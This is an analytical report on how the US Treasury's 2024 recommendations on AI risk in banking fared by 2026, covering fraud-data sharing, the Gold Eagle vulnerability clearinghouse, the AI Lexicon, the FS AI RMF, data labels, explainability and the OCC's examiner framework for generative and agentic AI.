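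An exchange like this could help small banks quickly, because they don't need AI to check a payment against a list of suspect accounts. It would do less to narrow the fraud data divide, because warnings about individual accounts don't provide the large collection of legitimate and fraudulent transactions that a bank needs to train a model.

Treasury suggested that the government's historical fraud reports could help fill such a collection, with safeguards. It promised to work with the association and FS-ISAC to share more of its own fraud data, and said its chief AI officer would assemble an anti-fraud "surge team" from across the department. It set no deadline for either. Treasury cited its Bureau of the Fiscal Service as an example of what it could offer. The bureau, which handles federal payments, had recovered more than $375 million in fiscal 2023 after introducing a detection process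 that uses AI. The result suggests Treasury had useful experience to share, but it does not measure any benefit to banks.

To address the capability gap, Treasury promised to bring core providers together with the industry, their regulators and consumer advocates to discuss what AI tools the providers were developing. It also said it would explore ways to give small institutions more access to AI through trade associations.

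### The Gold Eagle hub

Treasury's largest new role in 2026 concerned software flaws rather than fraud. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, President Trump directed the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse for such flaws, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse's launch in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in and prioritising reports.

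According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Gold Eagle hub collects reports of flaws that AI models have found, resolves overlaps between them and ranks the flaws by priority. It sends selected reports to an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers and software makers coordinate fixes. Banks and other operators then have to install the fixes.

The order could help small banks in particular. It names community banks among the operators that should get easier access to cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced AI models "where appropriate". A small bank with such access might need fewer specialists to find flaws. It would still have to fix them, and Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists operators' limited resources among the practical problems the announcement left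 open. A bank that runs its core provider's software may also have to wait for the provider to act. Gold Eagle addresses software flaws, so it does not give small banks more fraud records.

Lawyers soon warned about the risks of taking part. A cybersecurity lawyer cautioned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that submitting a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. In *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) advise companies to check first whether their agreements with customers and suppliers allow them to share the information.

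Participation in the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse is voluntary, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) predicts that bank supervisors may eventually treat participation, or at least attention to the clearinghouse's findings, as part of sound risk management. Small banks might get some leeway, since Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in September 2026 that cyber oversight should reflect a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

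The main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It can shield companies from liability when they share cyberthreat information with the government, and can exempt what they submit from disclosure under public records laws. K&L Gates warns that these protections apply only under certain conditions, and that a report sent through a university's platform might not count as sharing with the government.

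The act's future has also been uncertain since it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress has revived it through short extensions, with brief lapses between them. By October 2026 a longer renewal had stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insisted on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Banks and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). At the time of that report, in early November, the latest extension ran only until 11 December.

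## What did the report ask for on terminology, standards and regulation, and what came of it?

In its March 2024 report, the U.S. Department of the Treasury called for a shared AI vocabulary for the financial sector, a version of NIST's AI risk framework written for finance, standard labels for training data, and better ways to explain what AI systems do. It also called for regulators to coordinate. The AIEOG, the partnership of regulators and financial firms, produced the vocabulary and the framework in February 2026, both for voluntary use. Regulation of generative AI remained unsettled. Bank regulators left it out of their main guidance on models in April 2026, and in November one of them issued a generative AI framework for its examiners that set no new expectations for banks.

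### A shared vocabulary

Treasury's interviewees disagreed on what "artificial intelligence" meant but thought the sector needed a common vocabulary, partly because vendors' descriptions of their products did not always match how banks understood them to work.

Treasury adopted the definition of AI in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that automatically build a model from data and use it to make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This probably includes a simple formula that a computer fits to past loans, but not a fraud rule that an employee writes by hand. Treasury noted that people often say "AI" when they mean only generative AI. A bank that used the term this way would report far fewer AI systems than one that followed the legal definition.

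Some of the disagreement over terms was about responsibility. One firm preferred "augmented intelligence", to stress that the people using a system make the final decision. Treasury also described the term as shifting responsibility to the user. That is less reassuring if the user is a junior employee who can't check the output. Treasury had doubts about "hallucination", the usual word for a generative model's false outputs. The word suggests that the model means something by what it produces, which may lead people to trust it too much.

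Treasury's own glossary was a modest start, with 23 entries, about two-thirds of them ordinary banking or security terms such as "firewall" and "community bank". It has no entries for machine learning, hallucination, deepfake or AI, though the report's introduction includes the legal definition of AI. Treasury wrote that it had based the glossary on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and NIST's work on attacks against machine learning, but the notes to the entries never cite the framework.

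The AI Lexicon of February 2026 was the fuller attempt. It contains common definitions of AI concepts, capabilities and types of risk, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. The definitions come partly from academic publications, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. The Lexicon has no legal force, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that examiners, auditors and contract negotiators will refer to it and to the risk framework released with it. It may help most in contracts, because a bank and a vendor that write the same definition into their agreement are less likely to misunderstand each other.

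Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that "Super Intelligence" became the preferred term in federal documents. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) adds that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

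The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has already had to use the new term, "super intelligence". The OCC defines it as everything "artificial intelligence" meant under the law that Treasury quoted in 2024, "as well as the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. This definition includes a bank's ten-year-old fraud model, although AI researchers usually keep the word for systems far more capable than people. The new term seems more likely than "hallucination" to make people trust a system too much.

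### How banks fitted AI into their risk management

Most banks already divided responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence", and those Treasury interviewed were adding AI to this arrangement. For an AI fraud model, the first line would be the fraud department, which uses the model and must manage its risks day to day. The second would be the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and pass serious problems up to senior management. The third would be the auditors, who check that the other two do their jobs.

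The arrangement depends on people recognizing when a model is wrong. Many institutions told the FSSCC committee, whose paper Treasury reprinted, that they relied on a person to review AI output. The committee noted that reviewers differed in experience and could wrongly come to believe the output was correct.

Banks also used NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers where an organisation uses AI and what could go wrong, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers dealing with the risks. Several banks were writing their own frameworks based on NIST's and others. They listed their AI risks and matched them to existing controls. A bank might find that it could easily extend its ban on emailing customer files to outsiders to cover chatbots, but that it had no control against poisoned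 training data.

Treasury thought NIST's framework needed more substance on governance, particularly for finance. Members of the FSSCC committee were using the framework alongside three published catalogues of threats to AI systems and the OCC's guidance on models. They wanted someone to map all of these to each other or to write a version of NIST's framework for the financial sector. Treasury promised to help NIST's AI Safety Institute set up a working group to do this.

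### The framework for finance

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) appeared on the same day as the Lexicon, though not by the route Treasury had planned. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, published it after more than 100 financial entities worked on it under the FSSCC and the AIEOG. NIST played a "pivotal role", according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services for applying it, so its description of the contents is more useful than its praise. Firms do not have to adopt the framework (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

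The framework has four parts:

- a questionnaire, which places a firm in one of four stages of AI adoption: Initial, Minimal, Evolving or Embedded;
- a matrix of risks and 230 "control objectives", meaning things a firm should achieve to limit those risks;
- a guidebook on how to use the questionnaire and the matrix;
- a reference guide with examples for each objective.

A credit union that uses AI only to summarise internal documents containing no customer data would probably be placed in the Minimal stage by the questionnaire. The credit union would then look up that stage's objectives in the matrix. If one of them is GV-1.1.1, it has to identify the laws, regulations and contracts that apply to its AI, build them into its policies and daily work, and keep checking them for changes. The reference guide gives five example controls for this objective and four examples of evidence that a control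 works. In an invented example, the compliance officer might review new AI laws every three months, with dated minutes and a revised policy as evidence.

A firm in the Initial stage has 21 objectives to consider, and a firm in the Embedded stage has all 230. The reference guide contains 1,150 example controls and 920 examples of evidence for the whole framework. These are illustrations, so no firm has to work through them all, but a small compliance team would still need a while to read them.

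A firm's stage depends on how it uses AI, not how many people it employs. KPMG says the Embedded stage includes autonomous decisions with sensitive data. A small bank using a purchased fraud tool that automatically blocks customers' payments might fit that description, and would then face the same list as a very large bank. This is somewhat reasonable, because a blocked payment harms a customer as much at a small bank as at a large one.

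### Labels for data

Banks told Treasury they worried about the data behind commercial generative AI, mainly because of privacy and legal liability. They also wanted to keep their own data out of vendors' future models, so some were tagging internal files with permissions. A number had put one executive in charge of tracing where the bank's data came from and where it went.

They asked for a standard description of a vendor's AI system, similar to the nutrition label on food. These are the questions Treasury listed for such a label, with invented answers for a customer-service chatbot:

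| Question | A vendor's answer | What the bank could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What data trained the model? | Public web pages and 2 million customer-service transcripts | Ask whether the transcripts contain personal details |
| Where did the data come from? | A web archive and three client banks | Check whether the clients gave permission |
| What happens to data that users submit? | The vendor keeps it for 30 days and does not train on it | Write the limit into the contract |

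Treasury's glossary suggests adding scores for data quality, personal information and toxic content.

The label was modeled on the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a bank can search its lists for every product that contains it. Training data is harder to list, because software components have names and version numbers, while a language model may learn from billions of web pages that its maker can realistically describe only in broad categories. A bank also can't easily check the label, since it rarely sees the data. Even a false label, though, would give the bank a written statement to hold the vendor to.

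Treasury promised only to work with the industry, NIST and two other agencies to find out whether labels deserved more exploration. It later listed data practices among the subjects of the AIEOG's 2026 series, so the topic stayed on the agenda.

### Explaining what a model did

Most of the firms Treasury interviewed found it hard to explain the output of advanced machine-learning models, especially generative AI. They therefore limited generative AI to uses where people were unlikely to demand an explanation. A customer is entitled to know why a bank refused a loan, for example, while an employee who gets a poor meeting summary can read the notes instead.

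Treasury defined explainability in two ways. In the main text, it is a system's ability to give the rationale for its output consistently. The glossary, which follows NIST, also requires that people can understand the explanation, that it correctly reflects how the system produced the output, and that the system runs only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. A chatbot can easily meet the looser definition because it will produce a fluent reason for almost anything, but it is much harder to establish whether that reason describes what happened inside the model.

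In the meantime, Treasury advised firms to use clean training data and avoid generative AI wherever an explanation was necessary. It also pointed out that nobody had a comprehensive method for testing and auditing such systems from the outside, and that the sector needed one that worked for firms of any size. It promised to study the problem further with NIST and the industry.

The AIEOG's series also covered explainability. In Britain, an industry group that advises regulators was finishing its own study of generative AI in June 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that the group chose an outcome-based definition of explainability, which focuses on understanding decisions and whether systems behave as they should. This standard is more practical for a language model because a bank can test the model's behaviour without knowing what each of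 its billions of parameters does. It is less useful to a customer who wants to understand one decision rather than the system's general record.

### Existing rules, and a gap that opened in 2026

Treasury said in 2024 that existing rules applied to AI even where they did not mention it. Financial regulators generally avoid writing rules for particular technologies. They expect a bank to manage AI as it manages everything else, with stronger controls where the business is riskier. Treasury listed the relevant rules and guidance on models, technology, data and vendors, but declined to say whether they had gaps.

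Financial firms differed on how detailed regulators' guidance should be. The FSSCC committee asked regulators to set clear goals, judge each firm's overall risk management, and leave the methods to the firm. It argued that regulatory uncertainty could delay useful tools even at banks with good controls. Several of Treasury's interviewees said that smaller institutions might benefit from more detailed guidance, while larger ones typically preferred flexibility. This is unsurprising, since large banks have lawyers and risk specialists to interpret general principles.

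Model risk management was probably the most important item on Treasury's list. It is the validation, monitoring and governance that supervisors expect for the models banks rely on, and the guidance on it dated from 2011. Treasury wrote that the guidance's principles were relevant to AI, and most institutions in the FSSCC committee's discussions were basing their controls on the OCC's version.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the OCC rescinded that 2011 guidance and replaced it with a new version, which the OCC (2026) issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The new version leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that bankers now have to sort out many of the problems themselves.

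The complaint seems fair. A bank that read Treasury's report in 2024 could use the 2011 guidance as a starting point for a chatbot, but by May 2026 it had no equivalent guidance that covered chatbots. The change also left the FS AI RMF out of date within two months of its release, because the framework draws partly on the 2011 guidance. But methods for validating a credit model do not apply neatly to a system that can answer the same question differently each time, and guidance that applied them anyway might have been worse than none.

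### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI. It mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, had a person review and approve it, and expects to update it regularly.

The framework's main principle is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This principle usefully corrects the habit of treating the newest model as the most dangerous. The framework also addresses the danger of giving AI too many permissions, which was missing from Treasury's 2024 list of attacks. Examiners may treat the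 breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The OCC also separates two kinds of human supervision. An employee "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while an employee "on the loop" watches the system and can step in. If an agent makes 5,000 payments an hour, nobody can approve each one properly, so the bank would have to rely on watching. That protects customers only if the employee notices a problem and stops the agent before the money has gone.

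The framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should adapt their work to a community bank's size and complexity, and should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks still have good reason to read the framework because their examiners will be reading it. Morrison Foerster's lawyers similarly describe it as an insight into what examiners may consider.

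### Coordination between regulators

Some institutions told Treasury they feared that state, federal and foreign regulators would each write different rules for AI. Treasury promised to work with the FBIIC and the FSSCC to map existing and expected rules on cybersecurity and fraud, and suggested that regulators might set up coordinating groups for AI. The AIEOG was one such group. The FS AI RMF does part of the mapping, since it draws on the European Union's AI Act and Singapore's guidelines as well as American guidance, but it is a voluntary framework, and listing its sources does not fully show what the law requires.

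Treasury mostly promised to continue its existing international work, which included talks with Britain and the European Union and co-chairing a Group of Seven committee on cybersecurity with the Bank of England.

American and European supervisors have since taken different approaches. The European Central Bank issued its mandate on AI and cybersecurity in October 2026, while the OCC's framework a month later set no expectations for banks. The ECB's mandate concerns attacks on banks, whereas the OCC's framework concerns banks' own AI. Still, an American bank with a large European business now has firm instructions from the ECB but only a non-binding framework from the OCC, which is close to what the interviewees had feared.

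### Did the 2024 report lead to the 2026 resources?

Treasury did not mention the March 2024 report when it announced the 2026 resources. Their resemblance could be a coincidence, since any list of AI's problems in banking would probably include terminology, fraud and explainability.

Some details make it less likely that the later work resembles the 2024 report by coincidence. In 2024 Treasury said it would develop a lexicon with the FBIIC and the FSSCC, and those two bodies produced one. Treasury also wanted to extend NIST's framework for finance, and the FS AI RMF is built on that framework. In 2026 Treasury wrote that the AIEOG had addressed "identified gaps" and "AI-specific cybersecurity risks". The second phrase is almost the title of the 2024 report, but Treasury did not say who had identified the gaps.

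The FSSCC may better explain the finance version of NIST's framework than Treasury's report does. Its committee suggested such a version in February 2024, a month before the report came out, and the FSSCC then helped produce one. It might have done so without the report. Officials also had a political reason not to cite the report in 2026, because their own president had revoked the order that required it.

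The clearest written link to Treasury's work is in KPMG's explanation of why finance needed its own framework, which cites Treasury's December 2024 report on the wider uses of AI. At least one contributor to the framework was therefore drawing on Treasury's work from before the change of government, but the citation doesn't show that the March report prompted the framework.
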